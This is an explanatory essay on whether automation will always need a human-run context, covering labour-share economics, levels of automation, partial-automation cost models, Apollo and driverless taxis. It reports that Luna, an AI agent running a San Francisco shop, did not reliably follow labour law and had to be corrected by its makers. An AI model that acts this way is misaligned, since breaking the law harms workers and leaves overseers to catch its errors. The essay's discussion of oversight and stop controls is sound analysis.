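# Will automated systems always depend on a larger human-run context?

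## What the question asks

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It runs from the power loom and the industrial robot to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now write software, answer customers and, in a few trials, manage staff. So far, all of these machines have worked within a larger setting run by people. A mill owner bought the loom, a mechanic repaired it, merchants sold the cloth and courts enforced the contracts. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether machines will always work this way, however capable they become. AI systems might instead become the main layer of economic activity, with human work embedded in it.

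In 1978, the BBC science programme *Horizon* devoted an episode to the microprocessor. Its listing promised, among other things, "a warehouse that needs no staff", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Even if that was true, it described only the inside of one building. People still owned the warehouse, delivered goods to it and bought what came out. A sceptic who replied that the warehouse depended on hundreds of people would also have been right, because the two claims were about different parts of the same economy. In much of the disagreement about AI, the two sides are likewise describing different parts of the economy.

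### Terms

A task is a unit of work that can go to either a person or a machine. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes a plumber who diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and schedules appointments as well as fixing pipes. A machine might take over some of these tasks and leave the rest.

An automated system is a set of tasks, within some boundary, that machines do without a person acting at each step. The speaker must state the boundary, because "fully automated" has no definite meaning without one. The system's context is everything outside the boundary that the system needs in order to work or to have a purpose: inputs, repair, goals, buyers, and legal standing.

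The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to people as pay for their work. An interview excerpted by Conversable Economist (2025) puts it at roughly two-thirds for the economy as a whole. The labour share and the level of wages can move in opposite directions. A shop that has $1 million left after paying its suppliers, and spends $600,000 of it on wages, has a labour share of 60%. If the shop automates and then has $10 million left, of which it spends $1 million on wages, its labour share falls to 10%, although its staff as a group earn more than before. Something similar can happen to a country. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a working paper, attributes 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labour share.

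Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. The one that suits this question comes from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who defines it as AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute (the stock of computing resources available to run AI systems). *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assigns each kind of work a number, α, for the compute it takes to replicate one unit of what a person does. If α is infinite, no amount of compute is enough to do that work. An economy has AGI once α is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. The compute needed may still be far too expensive, so an economy with AGI in this sense could automate everything but might not find it worthwhile.

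### A bookshop, automated in four steps

The owners of an online bookshop might automate it one part at a time, starting with ordering. A program would track the stock, forecast sales and send orders to publishers. Retailers have had such systems for years. Autor and Thompson credit Amazon and its peers with pioneering them, and point out that the systems took over tracking and pricing, which once required training, and left clerks mainly counting and stocking.

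Next the owners automate the warehouse with robots that fetch and pack. According to Autor and Thompson, Amazon is leading an effort to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. The owners then automate customer service. A review from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes a notable fall since 2022 in the employment of young customer service representatives, while employment of older workers in the same occupation held steady or rose. That pattern is consistent with the automation of entry-level tasks but does not prove it.

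The last step is management, which an AI agent is handling in a live trial at a shop that sells books. (An agent is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps.) The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026 under an agent named Luna. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund of the start-up Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card and the goal of making a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna found the painters, advertised the jobs and interviewed the candidates. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handles stock and pricing, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

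The results are poor so far. After five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had taken in about $20,000 and incurred about the same amount in AI costs. Luna was asking $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and Andon Labs had stepped in several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law. One failing shop is weak evidence about what later systems can do. It is more useful for showing where people are involved when software manages a business.

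If the imaginary bookshop completes all four steps with better results, whether it is still an automated system in a human-run context depends on where one draws the boundary between the system and its context.

| Boundary drawn round | After ordering is automated | After all four steps | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordering program | Fully automated | Fully automated | At first the shop's staff; later, mostly other programs |
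| The firm | Mostly human work | Fully automated | Owners, publishers, carriers, buyers, courts |
| The supply chain | Mostly human work | Still mostly human: writing, editing, printing, driving | Power companies, machine makers, buyers, courts |
| The whole economy | Mostly human work | Hardly changed by one shop | The natural world |

The ordering program stays the same from the first step to the last, but its context changes from people to machines. At the other extreme, a boundary around the whole economy leaves no wider economy outside it. The question then becomes how much of the system inside the boundary is human, rather than what the system itself is inside.

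### Need, share and authority

"Automated systems will always sit inside a non-automated context" can mean at least three things. It can mean that machines will always need some human work (need), that human work will always make up a large share of the economy (share), or that people will always set the goals and keep the power to approve, veto and stop (authority). People switch between these meanings in argument, but they shouldn't, because any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

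Automated systems could still need people even if those people earned little and had no say in what the systems were used for. Suppose the bookshop's robots jam now and then and only a human hand can free them. Every warehouse keeps one technician, but the job pays little because millions of people could do it. AI systems do everything else, including deciding what the business is for. Petersson expects something like this need for human labour. In remarks quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, he said AIs "will be bottlenecked by physical labour". The example depends on technicians being plentiful. If they were scarce, their pay would rise, and a small amount of human work could earn a large share of income. The argument about weak links starts from this possibility.

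People could earn a share of income even if production didn't need them. For example, machines might be able to do every job in a bookshop while readers still paid extra for a human bookseller's advice. The economist Imas observes in *What will be scarce?* that before industrialisation, buyers knew the weaver and the baker, and the maker's reputation was part of the product. If buyers spent enough on human work for this reason, people could earn much of the economy's income while AI systems decided what to build and where to invest. It is unclear whether taste could sustain a large share. In Restrepo's model, people may keep some kinds of work and go on earning wages after AGI, but the compute needed to replicate their work limits their pay while the economy keeps growing, so the labour share tends to zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also distinguishes wages from the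 labour share. On the simplest modelling, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, but the labour share remains an open question.

People can have authority without the other two. Suppose machines do all the work in the bookshop. The income is then all profit and the labour share is zero, but the owners chose the goal and can close the shop at any time. Restrepo's result that most income eventually goes to compute is compatible with this, since somebody owns the compute. It is also compatible with owners who keep legal title but have lost any real influence over what happens.

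Doing work and directing it can raise very different questions. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-strong White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He treats deciding what such a body should do in future as a different and more important matter, which depends on whether AI *should* replace people. That seems right for authority generally. Engineering can settle whether machines need human workers, but not by itself who ought to be in charge, so a forecast that people will "always" hold authority is partly a forecast about law and politics.

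### Surroundings need not be human

Every automated system relies on its surroundings, but it does not follow that every automated system relies on people. That would follow only if one automated system could never serve as the surroundings of another. The bookshop's ordering program is already a counterexample, because by the fourth step it takes its budget from a management program and sends its deliveries to a robotic warehouse.

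Each business that Andon Labs builds runs on a lead agent, which acts as a sort of chief executive, with sub-agents under it for procurement, customer communications and logistics, according to Fortune (2026). The procurement agent gets its instructions from another program, and people are one layer beyond that program.

In every case known today, tracing the layers around an automated system eventually leads to people, as a defender of the short argument will point out. But that describes only the present outermost layer, and projecting it into the future requires separate evidence. The layers also need not form a neat stack with something on the outside. A power station could supply the data centre that controls the power station. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-run effects of AI, suggests that explosive growth might need only a fairly small loop of AI systems that develop ever better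 computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. He also concedes, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, that he has not shown how to automate each activity, and that automating 99% of what technological progress requires could have far smaller effects than automating all of it. The possibility of nesting therefore refutes a bad argument for dependence, but it doesn't settle whether machines could in fact do without people.

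The opposite mistake, which is just as common, is to conclude that a system needs no people because nobody works inside its boundary. Fortune reports that the two full-time workers at Andon Market are legally employees of Andon Labs, and Moneywise reports that the company's operations team still approves significant purchases, although Petersson describes his businesses as having zero human "decision-makers".

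### Which layer is dominant

Human and automated systems can each operate inside the other, so we need a way to tell which is the host. At Andon Market, for example, software already schedules the attendants' shifts, but people own the company. The dominant layer of an economy is the part, human or automated, that does most of the essential work, receives most of the income and makes most of the decisions, though each of these measures has problems.

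Essential work is work whose absence would stall everything else. Restrepo's candidates include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics, and decision making. He gives design, hospitality and customer support as examples of work that need not expand for the economy to keep growing. Counting automated tasks would miss this difference. A bookshop that automates a thousand small tasks but still has to wait for one human signature has automated most of its tasks, but perhaps not the essential one.

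Income is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is easy to misread. Income "to the automated layer" means payment for the use of machines and compute, which goes to whoever owns them. A fall in the labour share therefore means that a smaller share of income pays for human work, even though some humans may be growing very rich.

Decisions are the hardest case. Luna makes nearly all of them at Andon Market by simple count, but the founders chose the location and the goal, and they can end the experiment. In August 2026 the shop dismissed an attendant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. According to NDTV, staff at Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. It isn't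 obvious who fired the attendant. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, describe a general pattern in which the person who delegates a task is involved at the start and then waits for the result. Asking whose decisions bind the others, and who could reverse them in practice, is a better test than counting decisions. By that test, people are still dominant at Andon Market.

### Where economists stand

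On 28 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* published "Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming? Three Economists Square Off", an exchange among David Autor of MIT, Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026).

Autor leans towards the view that human skills will remain valuable. "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work," he said in a passage quoted in MIT News' summary of *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, and he did not expect judgement, empathy and know-how to lose all economic value. That expectation is compatible with Restrepo's model, in which the labour share vanishes but people still earn positive wages. Autor and Thompson also take seriously a future in which cheaper and more capable machines displace human expertise and most adults can no longer count on earning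 much.

Korinek is more worried. A Carnegie Endowment paper sorts participants in the jobs debate by when they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and how strongly they expect new jobs to appear. It places Korinek among "the alarmed", alongside the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Autor, with an asterisk, among "the excited". Gimbel focuses on the transition, and in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, her pressing question is how painful the shock will be. Her group's study, summarised by Brookings, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

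Most of this dispute is about jobs over the next five or ten years. We can infer little from a stable labour market up to 2025 about whether machines will need people in 2060, or from a wave of layoffs, if one came, about who will set the machines' goals. Meduza's *Как искусственный интеллект повлияет на рынок труда* (2026) reports, in Russian, on a separate *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 economists. In it, Autor said that how widely the gains spread would depend on institutions and policy rather than on the technology, and that the United States was not ready.

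## Automation as a matter of degree

The imaginary bookshop became automated one task at a time. At no point did its owners flip a switch that turned a human business into a machine. Cases like this suggest a general argument:

1. Work divides into tasks.
2. People can automate each task in part.
3. No single further step of automation changes what kind of thing the process is.
4. So no fixed line separates automated activity from human-run activity.

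The first two premises are easy to support. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT were working on a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut. A computer then gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and repeated the cycle until the nut came off. The person and the machine each did part of the job, so it makes little sense to ask which of them removed the nut.

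The third premise is the weak one. It resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing all of them does. Even if the argument shows that there is no fixed line, it doesn't show that the two ends of the scale are alike.

People can also use the argument to reach opposite conclusions. One is that advanced AI merely continues past automation and will take over some tasks within a human setting, as looms and spreadsheets did. The other is that nothing will stop automation before it covers the whole economy, because no step along the way is special. Each conclusion depends on an extra premise that gradual change does not guarantee. The first requires the human setting to survive every step, and the second requires that somebody will always find the next step possible and worth paying for.

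### Measuring the degree

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot that could do one-off jobs on its own, so engineers had to decide how much of the work to give to a computer.

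Their work introduced a ladder of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a later version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

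Engineers had traditionally assigned each task to either the person or the machine. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) instead explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is going on and can cope when they have to step in.

Economists more often measure the share of tasks that machines do, or the human time that goes into each unit of output. These two measures can give very different results. Suppose the bookshop has 20 tasks and its staff work 100 hours to ship 1,000 orders, or six minutes per order. If the owners automate ten small tasks that take ten hours in total, they have automated half the tasks but saved only a tenth of the time. If they automate only packing, which takes 60 hours, they have automated a twentieth of the tasks and cut human time to 2.4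 minutes per order. If lower prices then bring in ten times as many orders, the staff will work 400 hours, four times as many as before, so the shop will employ more people even though it is more automated by both measures.

The share of tasks that a machine can do also depends on how finely the work is divided. The US Department of Labor's database of occupations lists "inspect motor vehicles" as one task for drivers of light trucks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) breaks the same task into about 20 visual checks, such as whether there is enough oil. A machine that did 19 of 20 checks would have done 95% of them without completing the official task.

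### The case against levels

In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. It objected that planners had turned a descriptive scale into a development plan, in which engineers would move from each level to a harder one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Board thought that the armed forces were using autonomy too little.

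The Board argued that this plan misrepresented how machines work. A mission consists of many functions, several of which run at once and change as the mission goes on, and people and computers can divide each one differently. The Board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, describes unmanned aircraft whose software reduces the crew's workload by navigating between waypoints. A crew could leave the steering to the computer and still decide what to look at and whether to fire, so no single number describes that aircraft's level of automation.

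The Board preferred to define autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within specified boundaries", self-governing (quoted in Bornstein, 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). Under this definition, autonomy applies to a particular action within a stated boundary, not to the machine as a whole.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, quote the Board's reasoning at length and add further objections. One is that the levels can't always be ranked, since it can be unclear which of two actions is "higher". Another is that automating a function changes the work that remains, so designers can't replace a person with a machine and leave everything else as it was.

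Bradshaw and colleagues also separate two properties that the word "autonomy" covers: self-sufficiency, which is how far a system can keep working without outside help, and self-directedness, which is how far it acts without outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Because a mistake would have been so serious, a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely. This policy kept the rovers' self-directedness low despite their capabilities, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance.

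The opposite error is over-trust, which means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Luna, the agent that runs the bookshop in San Francisco, arguably has too much freedom, given its lapses over labour law.

An automated system can depend on a human context in two ways. It lacks self-sufficiency if it needs human technicians, and it lacks self-directedness if it takes human orders. A single scale from "manual" to "autonomous" cannot describe a system that has one of these properties without the other. For example, engineers might build a mine that repairs itself for decades but still stops when its owner tells it to, or a trading program that nobody can overrule but that would fail within a week without human maintenance.

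### The cashier and the toaster

For most practical purposes, a supermarket cashier works like a machine, scanning each item, asking for the amount on the screen and following written instructions when something goes wrong. This is effective automation, meaning work done by people who in practice have so little room to deviate that they act like machines. How little room they have depends on what is at stake, what would happen to them if they deviated, and how many others would have to join in. A cashier who refused to charge a price she thought unfair would risk her job, and the customer would pay the same price at the next till.

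If an automated system is one in which machines do the tasks, the checkout is human-run. As long as everything goes to plan, replacing the cashier with a scanner would change very little. But when something happens that the instructions don't cover, such as a child getting lost or a $25 book ringing up at $2,500, the cashier may notice and choose to do something about it. She may also choose not to, since reporting a fault takes time and mostly benefits strangers.

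The case counts against the rule that a system is under human control if people work in it. The shop depends on the cashier and pays her a wage, but she has almost no say over what it does.

Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, imagines that people once made toast by holding bread near a fire, watching its colour and adjusting its position, which takes perception and judgement. A toaster can do without both because it holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable source of heat for a fixed time. Grace's other examples include an oven that cleans itself by getting very hot, and a rabbit-shaped mould that replaces a carver's knowledge of what rabbits look like.

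Her explanation is partly economic. Human intelligence is flexible, so people tend to have some available for whatever comes up. When the same problem recurs often enough, it is worth paying once for an inflexible tool that fits it.

This complicates the second premise of the argument from degree. The toaster's designers changed the process so that nobody had to watch, rather than having the machine take over 20% of the watching, then 60%, then all of it. Predicting automation by when machines will match human judgement at a task can therefore be too pessimistic, because they may not need to match it. For example, the bookshop's robots don't need to recognise a novel by its cover if every copy has a barcode.

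The shortcut, however, makes the tool depend on its surroundings. A toaster works only with slices of roughly the right thickness and a steady supply of power, and a barcode works only if somebody prints it. The judgement now goes into designing the tool and its surroundings rather than into using the tool. A task can become fully automatic while the system that does it becomes more dependent on its context, whether provided by people or other machines.

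### Why firms stop partway

If automation comes in degrees, firms can choose how much of it to buy. Li and colleagues, most of them at MIT, model that choice and argue that a cost-conscious firm will often remain partially automated in the long run rather than move on to full automation.

Their model applies to visual tasks, such as checking luggage or reading X-rays. Suppose people currently do a task at a total labour cost of W. A fraction δ of their time goes on the visual part, which AI could in principle take over, and an AI system with accuracy *a* saves a fraction *r*(*a*) of that time. The firm's total cost is then

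(1 − δ·*r*(*a*)) × W + cost of an AI system with accuracy *a*.

Higher accuracy reduces the first term and raises the second. "Full automation" means that *r* equals 1, so the AI handles the visual part as accurately as people typically do, though not necessarily perfectly. People do the rest of the task whatever the value of *r*.

To calculate *r*, Li and colleagues treat a visual judgement as the removal of uncertainty. A zoologist who must identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species starts with an uncertainty, or entropy, of ln 500, about 6.2. If an AI system narrows the list to ten equally likely species, the remaining uncertainty is ln 10, about 2.3. The system has removed 63% of the original uncertainty, and on the model's assumptions it saves 63% of the zoologist's time if the job requires certainty. The evidence for linking time to uncertainty comes from psychology, where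 the time people take to choose rises in proportion to the entropy of the choice.

That evidence is stronger for quick choices than for professional work. A radiologist may spend as long checking a machine's shortlist as making a diagnosis from scratch. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate.

Automating the last part of a task takes the most data and computation, because AI systems improve with diminishing returns. In the fitted equation, the remaining error is a sum of terms, each of which shrinks as a power of one input (the amount of data, the number of training steps or the size of the model). For a simple two-way classification, the exponent on training steps is about 0.4, so halving that part of the error takes between five and six times as many steps, and halving it again takes about 32 times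 the original number. Li and colleagues estimate that a small system saves 80.4% of human time on a two-way task, while one with four times the data and 100 times the training computation (a model 20 times the size, trained for five times as many steps) saves 91.1%.

A simplified example shows why a firm might automate only part of a task even when automating all of it would save money. Suppose an inspection task costs $1 million a year in wages, and each tenth of the work a machine takes over saves $100,000. Automating the first 80% costs $200,000 a year, the next 10% costs $60,000 and the last 10% costs $400,000. Full automation would cost $660,000 a year, which is less than using people alone. But stopping at 90% would cost only $360,000, including the remaining $100,000 in wages.

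Li and colleagues identified 420 visual tasks in the US economy and surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the occupations, asking among other things how often workers make mistakes. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o estimated how many checks each task involves, and five researchers reviewed its answers. The team also trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations to measure how accuracy changes with data, training and size. For engineering costs, they relied on a single IBM project, which involved forecasting rather than vision. After adjusting for inflation, they estimated that a system costs $2.14 million to build and about $295,000 a year to maintain.

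The results depend heavily on how many firms can share a system. The percentages below are shares of total pay for visual work that AI could technically do.

| Who shares each AI system | Fully automated | Saved by partial automation | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: each firm builds its own | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

When each firm must build its own system, more than 99.99% of firms automate none of these tasks, because most are too small to recover the engineering cost. When firms in the same narrow industry share systems, automation becomes worthwhile for tasks that account for 96.7% of the pay. Even then, complexity limits how much work can be automated. Airport security screeners, whose checks involve few categories, could hand over about 24% of their working time, nearly all of it to full automation, while zoologists, who must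 choose among more than 250 categories, could hand over about 6%, all through partial automation.

These results concern only one kind of AI. Even with economy-wide sharing, the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all US pay.

### Whether falling costs change the answer

The model explains well why a firm facing today's costs might stop partway, but, as the table shows, it gives much weaker support to the claim about the long run. Sharing a system spreads its development cost over more users, which is much like a fall in price for each of them. In the model, this shrinks partial automation from most of what firms automate to a small remainder.

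In the inspection example, likewise, if every AI cost falls by four fifths, automating the last 10% of the work costs $80,000 instead of $400,000. That is still almost seven times as expensive as the 10% before it, but it is less than the $100,000 in wages it saves, so the firm automates everything. The firm compares the cost of the final stretch with wages, not with the cost of the stretch before it. Li and colleagues expect collaboration between people and AI to last because the final stretch costs so much more than the earlier ones, but they also note that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" of reasonably complex tasks in their setting.

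How fast costs would fall is less clear. The calibration divides the price of computing by 1.22 each year over a system's five-year life, but cheaper computing would not reduce other costs. Engineering and maintenance alone come to about $3.5 million over those five years. Even if data and computing were free, a firm would need to save well over $700,000 a year on a task to cover that. Labelled data is also expensive in the model, where each example costs eight times as much as a worker's own judgement. AI that could write and maintain software, or label data reliably, might reduce these costs, but the calibration does not include this effect.

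Partial automation could still last for other reasons. Some tasks may require an accuracy that no amount of training can reach, and others may be so rare or so local that few firms can share a system. Buyers might demand better than human accuracy once machines can provide it, which would raise the standard for full automation. Wages might fall, making it cheaper to keep people on. Li and colleagues hold wages, required accuracy and the list of tasks fixed, so their model can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is. But it does show that automation stops wherever the next step costs more than it saves. Gradual progress alone therefore doesn't support the second conclusion drawn from the argument from degree, that nothing stops automation before it is complete.

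### When small steps have abrupt effects

The other conclusion, that advanced AI merely continues what came before, faces a different problem. Even if automation advances in small steps, its consequences may be abrupt, just as a lake that cools by the same amount every night can freeze over in just one.

Whether there is a threshold depends on which consequence is being considered. If the labour share falls from 3% to 2%, then to 1% and then to zero, the last step is much like the others, at least in the national accounts. Automating the final 1% of tasks may affect output far more than automating the 1% before it. Authority is the clearest case of a threshold.

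A company that runs delivery robots might employ people to supervise them remotely. In an eight-hour shift, a supervisor with ten robots can give each one 48 minutes of attention. With 100 robots, each gets just under five minutes, and with 1,000, each gets 29 seconds. These are differences of degree. If the company then dismisses the supervisor, it removes only 29 seconds of human time per robot, the smallest reduction in the series, but it also leaves nobody within its system who can intervene when, for example, a robot blocks an ambulance.

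A defender of the argument from degree might reply that 29 seconds was never real supervision, so nothing important has changed. Sometimes that will be true. In 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing number of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs may stop paying attention, or approve whatever the screen suggests because every pause costs money. A supervisor like that is in much the same position as the cashier, and the company may have lost effective control long before it cut the job.

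But anyone who replies this way accepts that there is a threshold and disputes only where it lies. The ratio of robots to people is a poor guide to where that is. If each robot needs five minutes of help once every 20 days, 1,000 robots generate about four hours of work per shift, which one person can manage if the calls are spread out. If a faulty update sends all the robots astray at once, that person can't deal with them one by one, but a button that stops the whole fleet would be enough. One supervisor with that button might control a million robots, whereas one supervisor for every ten robots might control very little if the supervisors have no button and neither the time nor the information to act.

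The threshold also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A company with no supervisors may still have owners who can shut it down, and a city can ban the company's robots from the streets. People lose the last chance to intervene only when nobody outside the system can stop it either. A computer that waits for a veto is one level below one that acts and reports afterwards on the ten-level ladder. That difference may hardly matter for one delivery robot with an owner nearby, but it would matter a great deal for a system that nobody else could stop.

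A company can dismiss its last human supervisor in an afternoon, but reversing that step can be harder. A few years later, the company might have to find somebody who still understands the robots and rebuild the controls that let a person stop them. By then, customers and other firms may have come to rely on a service that never pauses.

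## The argument from past machines

Engineers have often set out to remove the last human operator from a machine and ended up giving the operator a different job. David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at MIT, collected such cases in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). They support an inductive argument, one that projects a pattern from known cases onto new ones:

1. For decades, engineers have promised fully automated vehicles for the deep sea, the air, the battlefield and space.
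2. In each field, the most advanced vehicles in use still have people somewhere in the system, though often in new places and doing new work.
3. Cars and other new machines resemble these vehicles in the ways that matter.
4. So automation will go on moving human work without ending it.

"I'm not arguing this from first principles," Mindell says in MIT News' *Robots and us*. He told IEEE Spectrum that his book contains 30 to 40 examples, and that in all of them, human judgement and experience tempered the machine's autonomy.

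Mindell uses these cases to argue against three beliefs he calls myths. The myth of linear progress is that machines advance from direct human control to remote control and then to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that a machine takes over a person's job and leaves everything else as it was. The myth of full autonomy is that a machine can work entirely on its own.

### Apollo and other cases

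People originally expected the Apollo missions to fly to the Moon automatically, with the astronauts as passengers. Partly because of the astronauts' feedback, NASA gave them many critical functions, including the landings. On Apollo 11, in July 1969, the computer was steering the lunar module towards a crater surrounded by boulders. Neil Armstrong switched to a mode in which he chose the craft's tilt and rate of descent, while the computer calculated how to fire the engine and thrusters. He flew past the boulders and landed on smoother ground.

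Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated than NASA's. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that this was mainly because their analogue computers were less advanced. Apollo's digital computer allowed NASA to include the astronauts more fully. This counts against the idea of linear progress toward automation, since the better technology produced the less automated craft. It also counts against the idea that automation replaces people, because the computer changed what a pilot did without making the pilot unnecessary.

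NASA wanted Apollo to put people on the Moon, so there would be a pilot on board however good its computers were. On other missions, NASA has a reason to automate control. Bradshaw and colleagues describe its Remote Agent software, which was designed to direct distant spacecraft without people because signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with urgent problems. Apollo shows that better computers don't necessarily displace people, but it doesn't show that they never will.

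Mindell's other cases vary in the same way. Better communications made fully automated submersibles less useful, because even a little contact with people made the vehicles more effective. The US Air Force first envisaged its Predator drones flying without human help, but operating them took hundreds of people, as Mindell says in Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017).

The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory body that rejected levels of autonomy, made a more general claim. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, it told commanders that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree". That was probably true of military machines in 2012, but it doesn't show how far human supervision could shrink.

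The argument also depends on Mindell's choice of cases. He studied dangerous vehicles in changeable surroundings, where people have the most to contribute. A history of lifts would suggest a different pattern, since automatic lifts still need mechanics but put nearly all lift operators out of work. Mindell allows for such cases when he says that full autonomy can succeed in well-controlled places that change little.

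### Why people keep the hardest part

A pattern is more convincing if something explains it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge offered an explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. She argued that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest.

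In a highly automated plant, operators mostly watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Automation makes both jobs harder. People struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Their manual skills fade without practice, so they may be least prepared to take over when the plant is behaving strangely. If the designers chose a computer because it uses more information in less time and makes better decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anybody to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

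Her account explains how human work can become harder as it shrinks. The conclusion that some will always remain also requires the premise that designers will keep finding tasks they cannot automate. Tasks that are hard to automate are not always hard for people. Shutting down a failing reactor is hard for anyone, but wiping a car seat is easy for most people and still difficult for robots. Leftover work that most people can do may pay badly, like the job of freeing the bookshop's jammed robots.

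### Driverless taxis

Cars have since become a test of the argument. In 2015 Mindell argued that full automation was not their logical endpoint and predicted that Google's fully driverless approach would not be the most successful. He asked IEEE Spectrum, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" He expected driverless vehicles in niches such as Disney World, university campuses and military bases.

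Google's project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in October 2026 and listed 15 more as next. Paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week earlier in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

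Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an obvious interest in a favorable comparison, but this one is at least a serious answer to Mindell's question.

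Waymo's rivals rely on people to different degrees. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Motional's cars typically still run with a person on board to supervise. Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. The newsletter Changing Lanes says Zoox's remote staff only advise the car, as Waymo's do, while the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving.

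So Mindell was wrong about the niches, but it is too early to say whether he was wrong about which approach would succeed commercially. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

Regulators are also still deciding where driverless cars may operate. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in Bulgarian. Waymo limited commercial freeway rides in every market that had them but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

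### The people behind the empty seat

In an ambiguous situation, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. But Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

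Waymo sends other staff out to deal with flat tyres, mechanical faults and collisions. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, a depot worker tells Reist (2026) about cleaning the cars. The cars are electric, so they also need charging. Before Waymo opens in a new city, human drivers map the streets.

Some of the work falls on people whom Waymo doesn't employ. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into a stopped car and, while in contact with the company, spent nearly a minute turning off the automated system and driving the car into a garage. In The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026), a passenger who had dozed off recalls Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right.

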